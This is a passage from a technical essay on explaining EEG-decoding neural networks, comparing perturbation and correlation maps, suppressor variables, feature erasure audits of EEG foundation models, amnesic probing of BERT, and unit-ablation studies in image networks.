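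The tutorial concludes from the two resulting maps that the network learned to use the difference in alpha between the two sides of the head. It also cautions against reading the positive values as a rise in alpha.

According to the tutorial's log from 2018, the 12 rounds took about eight minutes, or roughly 42 seconds each. Running the network on the altered signals took less than a second per round, and drawing the noise and transforming the signals took most of the remaining time. At that speed, the 400 rounds of the original study would take between four and five hours.

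### The gradient version

A faster method uses no noise. *Perturbation Visualization* credits the idea to the machine-learning researcher Klaus-Robert Müller. The software that trains a network already calculates derivatives by working backwards from the output, a procedure called backpropagation. The inverse Fourier transform is a sum of cosines, so backpropagation can continue through the voltages to the amplitudes that produced them:

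∂s/∂A(e,f) = Σ ∂s/∂x(e,t) · cos(2πft + φ(e,f)),

where the sum runs over all time points t. The first factor is the effect on the score of a small change in voltage at time t. The second is the amount by which that voltage changes when the amplitude grows by one unit. One run forwards and one backwards through the network give the derivative of a class score with respect to every amplitude at every electrode.

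For a network that responds in proportion to each change, the derivative is the gⱼ of the earlier formula, and the two versions produce the same pattern. For other networks, a theorem by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, gives the exact relation. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then

mean of ∂s/∂Aⱼ over the noise = cov(εⱼ, s) / σ².

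The left side is the derivative averaged over many noisy copies of the input. Here σ² is 1, so the covariance between noise and score equals this averaged derivative. The map shows the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of the score changes. For a given class, this divisor is the same at every electrode and frequency. The noise version therefore maps the average slope over a neighbourhood of each trial, while the gradient version maps the slope at the trial itself.

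The two can differ greatly if the score is bumpy. Suppose it depends on one amplitude as s = 0.5A + 0.2·sin(10A), a steady rise with small ripples. The slope is about 1.8 at A = 7.0 and about −1.4 at A = 7.2. Averaged over noise with variance 1, it is 0.5, the slope of the steady rise, so the gradient at a single trial could have the wrong sign. *Perturbation Visualization* makes the same point in general terms: the gradient version may be less informative if the network is very nonlinear close to an input but roughly linear over a wider range. Averaging the gradient over hundreds of trials smooths out some of the ripples, because each trial sits at a different point on the curve.

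SmoothGrad is a compromise that averages the gradients from several noisy copies of each trial. By the theorem, it converges to the same answer as the noise version. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, it needed fewer noisy copies to converge than a method that fits a straight-line model to the outputs. Their bounds suggest that this difference matters with thousands of amplitudes, because the number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad. For the fitted model, it grows slightly faster than the number of features itself.

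A slope measures sensitivity, which differs from how much a frequency contributed to a particular prediction. If a score equals 0.5A and the amplitude A is 7, the slope is 0.5, but the contribution relative to a signal without that frequency is 3.5. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) calculates such contributions. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline signal to the actual one and adds up the gradients along the way, using an inverse Fourier transform or another reversible transform. The contributions of all the frequencies sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two signals. Unlike a perturbation map, the method treats the amplitude and phase of a frequency together, as one complex number.

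Kechris and colleagues tested the frequency map on a small network they built by hand, so they knew how it worked. One of its two filters passed frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passed those above. For waves near 1 Hz and near 4 Hz, the frequency map correctly picked out the single component that drove the output. A map of the same network over time highlighted regularly spaced moments in the wave, which made it hard to tell that the output depended on frequency.

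## Why can the two maps disagree?

A linear network is simple enough to show exactly how the two maps can disagree. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, so its output is y = w·x. The inputs can be any features, such as alpha amplitudes at different electrodes. To make the maps comparable, we compute both for the same output y, keep the signs in the correlation map, and leave out its untrained baseline.

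### Both maps for a linear network

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs (a matrix here, not a summation sign). Its entry Σᵢᵢ is the variance of xᵢ, and Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ. Because the output is a weighted sum, its covariance with xᵢ is

cov(xᵢ, y) = w₁Σᵢ₁ + w₂Σᵢ₂ + … = (Σw)ᵢ,

and its variance is wᵀΣw. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation map:

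rᵢ = (Σw)ᵢ / (√Σᵢᵢ · √(wᵀΣw)).

The perturbation map follows from the earlier formula for a score that responds in proportion to each change. The sensitivities gᵢ are now the weights, so

rᵢ = wᵢ / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …). Σ does not appear in this result. The perturbation map depends on the weights alone, whereas the correlation map mixes each input's weight with the weights of all the inputs correlated with it.

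If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance v, then Σw = vw, and the correlation map also reduces to wᵢ/‖w‖. Both conditions are necessary. For example, two uncorrelated inputs with equal weights but standard deviations of 10 and 1 score 0.995 and 0.10 on the correlation map, but 0.71 each on the perturbation map. Alpha amplitudes vary by many more microvolts than high-gamma amplitudes, so the maps can disagree in this way on EEG data even when the features are uncorrelated. Scaling the perturbation noise to each input's natural standard deviation would remove this disagreement.

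Brain researchers and statisticians use other names for these two quantities. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls w the extraction filter and the vector proportional to Σw the activation pattern. In regression, the correlation between a predictor and the predicted outcome is called a structure coefficient. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* (Nimon, Zientek and Thompson, 2015) recommends reporting it alongside the regression weights whenever predictors are correlated, because the two measure different things.

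### An input that the network ignores

Suppose features a and b each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the network outputs b. The weights are (0, 1), so Σw = (0.8, 1) and the output has variance 1. Feature a scores 0.8 on the correlation map and 0 on the perturbation map. Feature b scores 1 on both.

The output has a correlation of 0.8 with a, so anyone who saw only the output could estimate a fairly well. But changing a while holding b fixed does not change the output. An EEG network that uses alpha amplitude at one electrode but not at the one beside it would produce the same pair of scores.

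A similar example is central to a dispute about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a function that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. x₂ gets half the credit for this (0.25) if the missing features are filled in with values that usually accompany the known ones, but none if they are filled in independently of the known ones.

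Janzing and colleagues conclude that the independent version is right, because it treats the inputs as causes of the output. They distinguish a network's inputs from the things in the world that those inputs measure. An experimenter can change the input value for one electrode without changing its neighbour's, even if no brain could change one signal without the other, and does not need a theory of how the brain links the two signals.

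Others disagree, including Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for risk management because the independent version tests the model on combinations of values that never occur (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the choice depends on the user's purpose. A loan applicant wants to know what influenced the model's decision, which the independent version shows. The conditional version may be better for a biologist looking for genes related to a disease, particularly if the model is sparse, meaning that it uses a few features and ignores others that are almost as informative.

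The same trade-off applies to the maps. Suppose a and b have a correlation of 0.99, and one network outputs b while another outputs (a + b)/2. On natural recordings their outputs have a correlation of 0.998, so they would make nearly the same predictions. Their correlation maps are also nearly the same, (0.99, 1) for the first network and (0.998, 0.998) for the second, but their perturbation maps are (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A perturbation map can therefore separate networks that behave alike on the recordings, which a correlation map can't do. However, the difference may be an accident of training, and a second training run could distribute the weights differently.

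### An input that cancels noise

Let s be a signal that the network should recover and d an unrelated disturbance, which might be the heartbeat in Haufe and colleagues' version of this example. Both have variance 1. One sensor records x₁ = s + d and another records only x₂ = d. The network outputs x₁ − x₂, which equals s.

The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. With weights (1, −1), Σw = (1, 0) and the output has variance 1. On the correlation map, x₁ scores 1/√2, or 0.71, and x₂ scores 0. On the perturbation map, they score 0.71 and −0.71. So x₂ affects the output as strongly as x₁ does, although it is uncorrelated with both the signal and the output.

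An input like x₂ is a suppressor. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition of a suppressor as an input that has no correlation with the outcome but improves the fit when added to a regression. It helps because it can be used to work out how much of the other input is signal. If x₁ is 3, the signal could have many values, but if d is known to be 2, the signal must be 1.

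The arithmetic shows when a network should use a suppressor. Let p be the correlation of x₁ with the outcome, q that of x₂ with the outcome, and c the correlation between x₁ and x₂. For variables scaled to variance 1, the best regression weights, as set out in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, are

β₁ = (p − qc) / (1 − c²) and β₂ = (q − pc) / (1 − c²).

For a suppressor, q = 0, so β₂ = −pc/(1 − c²), which is zero only if p or c is zero. Adding the suppressor to x₁ raises the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains from p² to p²/(1 − c²). In the example, p and c are both 0.71, and the share rises from 0.5 to 1. If both were 0.5, it would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. Good training therefore leads a network to use the suppressor, which makes the two maps disagree.

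A suppressor's weight can be positive, and it can be larger than the weight of the input that carries the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in x₁, but the best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so the classifier has to add the channels to cancel the noise. x₁ would score 0.45 and x₂ 0.89 on the perturbation map, but 0.90 and 0 on the correlation map. The suppressor can also be an earlier time period instead of another sensor. A classifier that compares activity before and after a stimulus may give a large weight to the period before it, which contains no response to the stimulus.

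In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores that several explanation methods give a suppressor in a two-input problem. When the noise in the two inputs was correlated, gradients, shuffling a feature's values and setting its weight to zero all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The covariance between input and output gave it zero. Wilming and colleagues count the non-zero scores as errors because they require an important feature to be statistically related to the outcome, but those scores are correct for someone asking what the network uses.

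An input can also be related to the class and still serve mainly to cancel noise. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for the surprising positive values on the right side of the alpha perturbation map for the right hand. Suppose that alpha amplitude is d − s on the left and d − 0.5s on the right, where s is evidence of right-hand movement and d is a fluctuation that both sides share. A network can recover s by subtracting the left amplitude from the right and doubling the result. If s and d have variance 1, the left side scores −0.71 on both maps, while the right side scores −0.45 on the correlation map and +0.71 on the perturbation map. Both signs on the right are correct, because alpha there is lower when the network's output for the right hand is higher, yet adding alpha there would raise that output. The correlation maps in the study could not have revealed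 this difference in sign because they show absolute values.

For the linear network that minimises squared error, the correlation map of the output shows even less about the weights. Nimon and colleagues note that a structure coefficient equals the feature's correlation with the true outcome divided by R, the correlation between the predicted and true outcomes. The map is therefore the ordinary feature–class map multiplied by a constant, however the weights are divided among the inputs. The Freiburg network is nonlinear and its training minimised a different error, but this is another reason not to infer much from the resemblance between its late correlation maps and the power–class maps.

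### Reading the two scores together

| Correlation map | Perturbation map | Example | What follows about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Feature b, which the network outputs | It uses the feature. The correlation may still include contributions from related features. |
| High | Near zero | Feature a, which only accompanies b | Its output carries information about the feature, but there is no sign that the feature itself affects the output. |
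| Near zero | High | The suppressor x₂ | It uses the feature, probably together with another one. The feature need not be related to the class. |
| Near zero | Near zero | A feature unrelated to the output and to every input used | Neither method gives evidence of encoding or use. Curved relations and effects that reverse between trials remain possible. |

These readings apply only when both scores describe the same output. The published maps describe different outputs, so placing a feature in the table also requires calculating its signed correlation with the class score.

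A high score also means something different on each map. For a linear network, the squares of the perturbation-map values add up to 1, so the values shrink as the network spreads its weight over more inputs. A perturbation score of 0.02 may therefore be among the largest on its map. Correlation-map values have no such limit, and a hundred nearly identical features could all score above 0.9.

### When the effect depends on the trial

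In a nonlinear network, the slope of the output with respect to a feature can change from trial to trial. For example, more alpha might raise a score when beta is weak and lower it when beta is strong. Both maps reduce these effects to one number per feature.

If the inputs are jointly Gaussian, the covariance between xᵢ and the output is still (Σw)ᵢ, where w now holds the network's average slopes. The perturbation map also reflects average slopes, taken over the noisy inputs, so correlated features and suppressors can make the maps disagree just as they do in a linear network. This is an approximation for EEG, because amplitudes are never negative and so aren't exactly Gaussian.

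An average can hide everything that matters, as an example from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, makes clear. There are two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, each centred on zero, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and the suppressor x₃ = d. A network that computes

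f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

gets every trial right, because the product is positive exactly when the signs match.

The slope of f with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂. It is 2 on a trial where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, −2 on a trial where the values are swapped, and zero on average over all trials. The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are s₂ and s₁, which also average zero, so the perturbation map is blank. The correlation map is blank too, because the product s₁s₂ is uncorrelated with each of the three inputs. Both maps can therefore be blank even when a classifier is perfect and uses every input.

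Taking the absolute value of each trial's slope before averaging prevents the cancellation. If s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, the average absolute slopes are 0.80 for x₁ and x₂ and 1.13 for x₃, so x₃, the suppressor, typically has the largest effect. The two kinds of measure still disagree on single trials. Gjølbye and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function around each trial and calculate the covariance of each input with that function's output. For x₃ this covariance is always zero, even on trials where its slope is large.

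### What counts as raising alpha power?

So far, each feature has been a separate input that an experimenter could turn up or down. Band power, by contrast, is calculated from many voltages, and an experimenter can raise it in many ways.

In the invented second of EEG, where the alpha wave shrinks from 10 to 4 microvolts halfway through, the average alpha power is 29 square microvolts. Suppose that a network's score for "right hand" is the drop in amplitude from the first half to the second. Here are three ways to double the power:

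| Change to the alpha wave | Amplitude, first half | Amplitude, second half | Alpha power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 29 | 6 |
| Enlarge it throughout | 14.1 | 5.7 | 58 | 8.5 |
| Enlarge the first half only | 14.7 | 4 | 58 | 10.7 |
| Enlarge the second half only | 10 | 11.5 | 58 | −1.5 |

Doubling alpha power raises the score in two cases and lowers it in the third, so we can't say how alpha power affects the score without specifying how the power changes.

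Research on causation describes the same problem for other quantities. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of two components with opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. An instruction to raise the total doesn't specify which component to raise, and the paper attributes part of the historic disagreement about high-cholesterol diets to this ambiguity. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) mentions a case closer to EEG, in which making a 30 Hz neural rhythm appear doesn't determine what each underlying neuron does.

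Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, put the point in a formula for linear systems. If component j has effect βⱼ on the outcome, and dⱼ is the amount by which it changes when the aggregate rises by one unit, then

effect of the aggregate = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + ….

The β values are properties of the system, while the d values depend on the intervention. If two components have effects of 1 and −1, raising their total by one unit has an effect of 1 if the whole increase goes to the first component, −1 if it goes to the second, and 0 if it is split equally. The total can also increase while one component decreases, which *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) calls an incongruent comparison.

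The ambiguity disappears if every way of producing a given total has the same effect. This would be true of cholesterol if a unit of either component carried the same risk. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that in some systems the average of many small variables can replace them without changing any causal conclusion. Whether this holds for band power in a trained network depends on what the network has learned.

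The perturbation map specifies an intervention, although a label such as "alpha" doesn't describe it fully. Because the noise is independent at every frequency, the average of the correlations from 7 to 13 Hz is proportional to the effect of adding the same number of microvolts to every amplitude in that range, at one electrode, with all phases fixed. A natural rise in alpha would probably be larger at the peak frequency and would affect many electrodes at once.

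The sign of a frequency band's effect on the score can depend on whether the amplitudes in the band increase by the same amount or by the same proportion. Suppose the amplitude is 7 microvolts at 10 Hz and 1 microvolt at 12 Hz, and the score changes by −0.02 per microvolt at 10 Hz and by +0.03 per microvolt at 12 Hz. Adding one microvolt to both amplitudes raises the score by 0.01, but doubling both lowers it by 0.11. Correlating the score changes with the change in total band power, instead of averaging the separate correlations for each frequency, would give the negative sign of the proportional increase.

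The timing of the change also matters. For the network that scores the drop in alpha, extra amplitude at exactly 10 Hz adds equally to both halves of the second and leaves the score unchanged. The difference between the halves comes from neighbouring frequencies such as 9 and 11 Hz, so raising their amplitudes with the phases fixed deepens the drop and raises the score. The average over the alpha band would then be positive, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network detects strong alpha rather than a drop in alpha.

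Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define a causal feature in a way that avoids the ambiguity. They study images, where pixels make up features such as a horizontal bar rather than cause them, just as voltages make up band power. They group together all the images that would have the same effect on a viewer's behaviour if someone showed them to the viewer, and the causal feature is whatever distinguishes one group from another. By this standard, alpha power is the feature a network responds to only if the network gives the same score to signals that have the same alpha power but differ in other ways.

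This is easy to test because an experimenter can run any number of altered signals through the network. The experimenter can raise a trial's alpha power to the same level in three ways, by enlarging the whole wave, one half of it or a single frequency, and compare the scores. If the scores are similar, it is reasonable to speak of the effect of alpha power. Scores of 8.5, 10.7 and −1.5, as in the example, would show that the network responds to something more specific than alpha power.

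## How often does a network encode a feature without using it?

In the linear example, a network's output carried information about feature a even though changing a had no effect. To find out how common such features are in trained networks, an experimenter has to measure encoding and use in the same network. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), the largest attempt with EEG, audited 63 known features in three models and five clinical tasks. Of the 945 combinations of model, task and feature, 847 (89.6%) met its test for encoding. Most of these also met its test for use (68.6% of all combinations), but 199 (21.1%) met only the test for encoding. By this count, the models did not use about one in four of the features they encoded, but weaknesses in the test for use make this figure unreliable.

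### The probe

The three models (CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM) are transformers, not convolutional networks. Their developers trained them on large collections of unlabelled EEG, and only a linear classifier on top of each was trained for the clinical tasks. The tasks were to detect depression, stress and seizures, and to classify sleep stages and seizure types. The features included band power, measures of irregularity, and correlations between electrodes.

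A linear probe tests whether a feature is encoded. At each of a model's 12 layers, a regression predicts the feature from the layer's 200 outputs, averaged over electrodes and time. The feature counts as encoded if R² reaches 0.04 at the best layer and is at least 0.01 higher than when the same regression predicts shuffled feature values or random numbers. The spectral features passed easily, with median R² between 0.7 and 0.85, but the 0.04 threshold is very low.

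The audit describes no untrained baseline, so the 89.6% shows how many features a probe can read from the models, not how many the models learned to extract. The audit also requires the best layer's R² to exceed the second-best layer's by 0.002, so a readable feature would count as not encoded if it were equally easy to read at its two best layers.

### The eraser

To test whether the network uses a feature, the audit removes that feature from the activations (the outputs of a layer) and measures how much worse the network performs. A perturbation map changes the network's input instead.

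Let h be the list of activations for one recording and z the value of the feature. The eraser first calculates

c = mean of (h − μₕ)(z − μ_z),

where μₕ and μ_z are the means. This is a direction in the space of activations, and it shows which activations vary with the feature and by how much. Scaling c to length 1 gives u, and the eraser then subtracts each recording's component along u:

h′ = h − u · [uᵀ(h − μₕ)].

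The edited activations h′ have no covariance with z in the training data, so a linear probe cannot predict z from them any better than by always outputting the mean. Most features are six numbers that summarise the values at all the electrodes, so the eraser removes up to six of the 200 directions. The later layers and the classifier then run as usual on h′.

A feature that passed the probe counts as used if erasing it reliably lowers the model's score on test data, after correcting for the 63 features tested, and lowers it more than removing random directions does. The audit ran further controls, including erasers built for shuffled feature values and a second probe that checked whether the erasure had worked. Its main text presents these controls as ruling out other explanations, but according to its appendix they don't affect which features count as used.

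### What else does the eraser remove?

Erasing a feature also removes whatever correlates with it, including the class label. Suppose a layer encodes only the diagnosis, so that h = a + b·y plus unrelated noise, where y is 1 for patients with depression and 0 for everyone else. Then

c = b · cov(y, z).

If a feature z is related to the diagnosis, the eraser removes the direction b, the only direction that carries the diagnosis. The model's score then collapses, and z counts as used even though the model never computed it. Such a feature could also pass the probe, since a correlation of 0.2 with the diagnosis is enough for an R² of 0.04. The feature's relation to the label could therefore explain these results just as well as it could explain a correlation map.

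Known features also overlap with one another. The audit lists a signal's variance and standard deviation as separate features, although variance is the square of standard deviation. Variance met the test for use in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and standard deviation in 10. Counting near-duplicates only once hardly changed the totals for each family of features, but this check doesn't show which of two correlated features a model uses.

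The eraser is also a simplified version of LEACE, an established method that removes a feature while changing the activations as little as possible. The simplified version ignores how much each activation varies. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and their correlations with a feature are 0.2 and 0.9. Their covariances with the feature are then 2 and 0.9, so the simplified eraser mostly removes the first activation, which is only weakly related to the feature. This removes 83% of the total variance. LEACE would make the feature equally unreadable with a change about one-fifteenth as large. If the model depends on the first activation for something else, only the simplified eraser would do serious damage.

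The random control doesn't rule out the possibility that the eraser does more damage simply because it removes more of the signal. The control removes at least as many directions as the eraser, but six random directions out of 200 contain on average only 3% of the variance, and the eraser tends to remove directions with high variance.

Some results suggest that this kind of damage occurred. When LaBraM classified seizure types, erasing any one of six features lowered its score from 0.700 to 0.171. The six included gamma power, the variability of the theta rhythm, and the coupling between slow and fast rhythms. A classifier that gave every recording the same answer would score about 0.17 on this three-class task. The erasures more likely broke the model than removed six equally indispensable features.

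On seizure detection, all 63 features met the test for use in LaBraM, with typical drops of only 0.02 to 0.03. The audit's uncertainty estimates came from resampling the 14,252 test segments instead of the patients. Segments from the same patient resemble each other, so this method makes small drops look more certain than they are.

An erasure test can also miss a feature that the network uses. A linear eraser can leave a nonlinear trace of the feature that later layers still use, or the model may have used the feature before the layer where the erasure took place. "Encoded only" therefore means that one particular erasure had no detectable effect.

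### Giving the feature back

An older experiment on language has a control that the EEG audit lacks. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier beat guessing the most common answer. They then gave the property's true value back to the model and retrained its last step. If the model's score at predicting words recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop; otherwise, the erasure also removed something else.

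| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

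BERT encodes where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt its predictions. Removing part-of-speech information severely hurt them, and restoring it reversed nearly all the damage. The result for grammatical relations is less clear, because removing information at random did almost as much harm and restoring the relations only partly recovered the score. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although with so few properties only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

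These results come from sentences that included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. Whether a network uses a feature can therefore depend on the task.

For an EEG model, the same control would add alpha power back to the erased activations and retrain the classifier. In the depression example, a feature that correlates at only 0.2 with the diagnosis could not restore the score, which would reveal the mistake. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a cruder method, removing whole components of the language model GPT-2, and cautions that the resulting damage can't be attributed to the chosen property alone.

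### The 79.3% figure

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* also reports that the features that met the test for use recover 79.3% of the models' advantage over a random baseline. To calculate this, the audit trained a simple classifier on those features for each model and task, and another on the same number of columns of random noise. The closure ratio is

(score with features − score with noise) / (model's score − score with noise).

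For CSBrain on sleep staging, this ratio is (0.741 − 0.191) / (0.792 − 0.191), or 0.915. The 15 ratios range from 0.45 for LaBraM on stress to 1.01 for LaBraM on depression, and their average is 79.3%.

A high ratio means that known features are enough to do the task nearly as well as the model. It doesn't show whether the model uses them, because the simple classifier works directly from the recordings. Two classifiers can also have equal scores but make mistakes on different recordings, so comparing their answers on each recording would be more informative.

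The selected features weren't always the best ones for the task. In 7 of the 15 cases, a classifier that received only the power in five standard frequency bands scored higher than one that received all the features that met the test for use. In classifying seizure types, for example, it scored 0.693, compared with 0.597 for the features selected for CBraMod. That task had only 109 training examples, so the classifier with fewer inputs may have overfit less.

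The audit reports that replacing the selected features with a random subset of the same size lowered the ratio by 0.05 to 0.15 in every case. This can't be right for LaBraM on seizure detection, because all 63 features were selected, so the only subset of that size is the full set.

### Is changing the input only correlational?

The audit's review of earlier work lists frequency-band perturbation among methods that "report correlations between input features and predictions", and adds that correlation doesn't establish causal use. Its example is easyPEASI, which Nahmias and Kontson published in 2020. This classification is unfair. *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* (2024) compares its own method with easyPEASI by removing frequency components from the input and measuring the network's accuracy again, which is an intervention. *Beyond Flattened Tokens*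 deletes frequency slices, which is also an intervention.

Schirrmeister and colleagues do report correlations, but with noise they added themselves, and they describe their aim as finding the causal effect of changes in power. The audit's stronger objection is that such studies usually cover a single task and one family of features. Input perturbations also don't show where in a network a feature matters. However, the class label can't create a false effect on a perturbation map, as it can with the eraser.

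### The dispute over selective units in image networks

Researchers who study image networks had a similar argument about individual units. In 2018, many of them were explaining networks by pointing to units that respond to one kind of object, which is evidence of encoding. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether networks depend on such units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

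(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In convolutional networks, they did this to a filter's outputs at every position at once.

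Morcos and colleagues found that removing a network's more selective units did not consistently do more damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a network that read handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less harm. A much larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, also showed no sign that selective filters mattered more. Morcos and colleagues note that they tested selectivity for classes, not features, so their results don't apply directly to a filter that follows alpha power.

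Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points.

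For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest change will often be sizeable by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units, which lowered accuracy on single classes by less. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most.

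One of their measures, the correlation between a unit's output and the network's predicted probability for each class, closely resembles a correlation map. A simple classifier used these correlations to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a unit. In networks it had not been fitted to, it was right for 38% of units. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, so the correlations contain information about use, but its predictions were wrong for most units.

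The two studies agree that overall accuracy barely depends on any one selective unit. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives another reason for the negative result. Units in later layers are more selective, but Morcos and colleagues had found that removing units from early layers does more damage. Pooling the layers can therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance even if the more selective units within each layer matter more, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

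When Amjad and colleagues removed units one layer at a time, selectivity was associated with importance in networks that used the common ReLU nonlinearity. Morcos and colleagues also analysed the layers separately and found no positive relation, so pooling units across layers can't fully explain the disagreement. But Amjad and colleagues used smaller, fully connected networks and removed units cumulatively instead of one at a time.

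### Why removing one unit can hide use

Suppose units A and B both output alpha power p, and the next layer takes the larger of the two. Removing either unit alone leaves that layer's output at p, so someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both would eliminate alpha power from the layer's output.

Large networks often contain this kind of redundancy. Amjad and colleagues report that removing a group of units often does more damage than the total from removing each unit alone. Zhou and colleagues removed units from the place network one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

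A perturbation map avoids this problem because changing alpha in the input affects both A and B. Erasing a direction from a whole layer also removes both copies. But a researcher might use a correlation map to find the filter that follows alpha power most closely, remove only that filter, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use alpha.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a comparison that accounts for redundancy. If a network relies on single units that respond to curves, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective that unit is. If the information is spread over many units, removing the combination of units that best represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any one of them.

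### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit also can't show whether a network needed to develop it, because the rest of the network learned to work with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. In one network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With stronger penalties, accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and then fell below it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks.

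A network could keep its selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, though the drop was much smaller in the last two convolutional layers. The experiment shows that networks can do well with much less selectivity, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units, because a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently.

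In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a network through 90 passes over ImageNet. Class selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few, but never disappeared. Removing selective units from these layers did more damage early in training than later, but at every stage it did less damage than removing random ones. Selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training only in the last group of layers.

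Suppressing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training clearly lowered the network's final accuracy, but suppressing it only after the first pass through the training data had almost no effect. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in these layers of a trained network are remnants of early training. Some features that a correlation map finds in a trained network could likewise be ones that the network needed while it was learning but no longer uses.

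## When does a perturbation give a misleading answer?

Because the noise is random, a reliable correlation on a perturbation map comes from a real effect on the network's scores. But the map can miss features that the network uses, and the altered signals may be so unusual that the network's response to them is little evidence of how it handles real recordings.

### How large is the noise?

Schirrmeister and colleagues added noise with variance 1 to every amplitude. The relative size of this change depends on how the software scales its Fourier transform. In the invented second of EEG, a wave that swings 7 microvolts either side of zero has an amplitude of 7. Many programs skip the division that this scaling requires. For a four-second trial of 1,000 samples, they give the same wave an amplitude of 3,500, which adding 1 barely changes.

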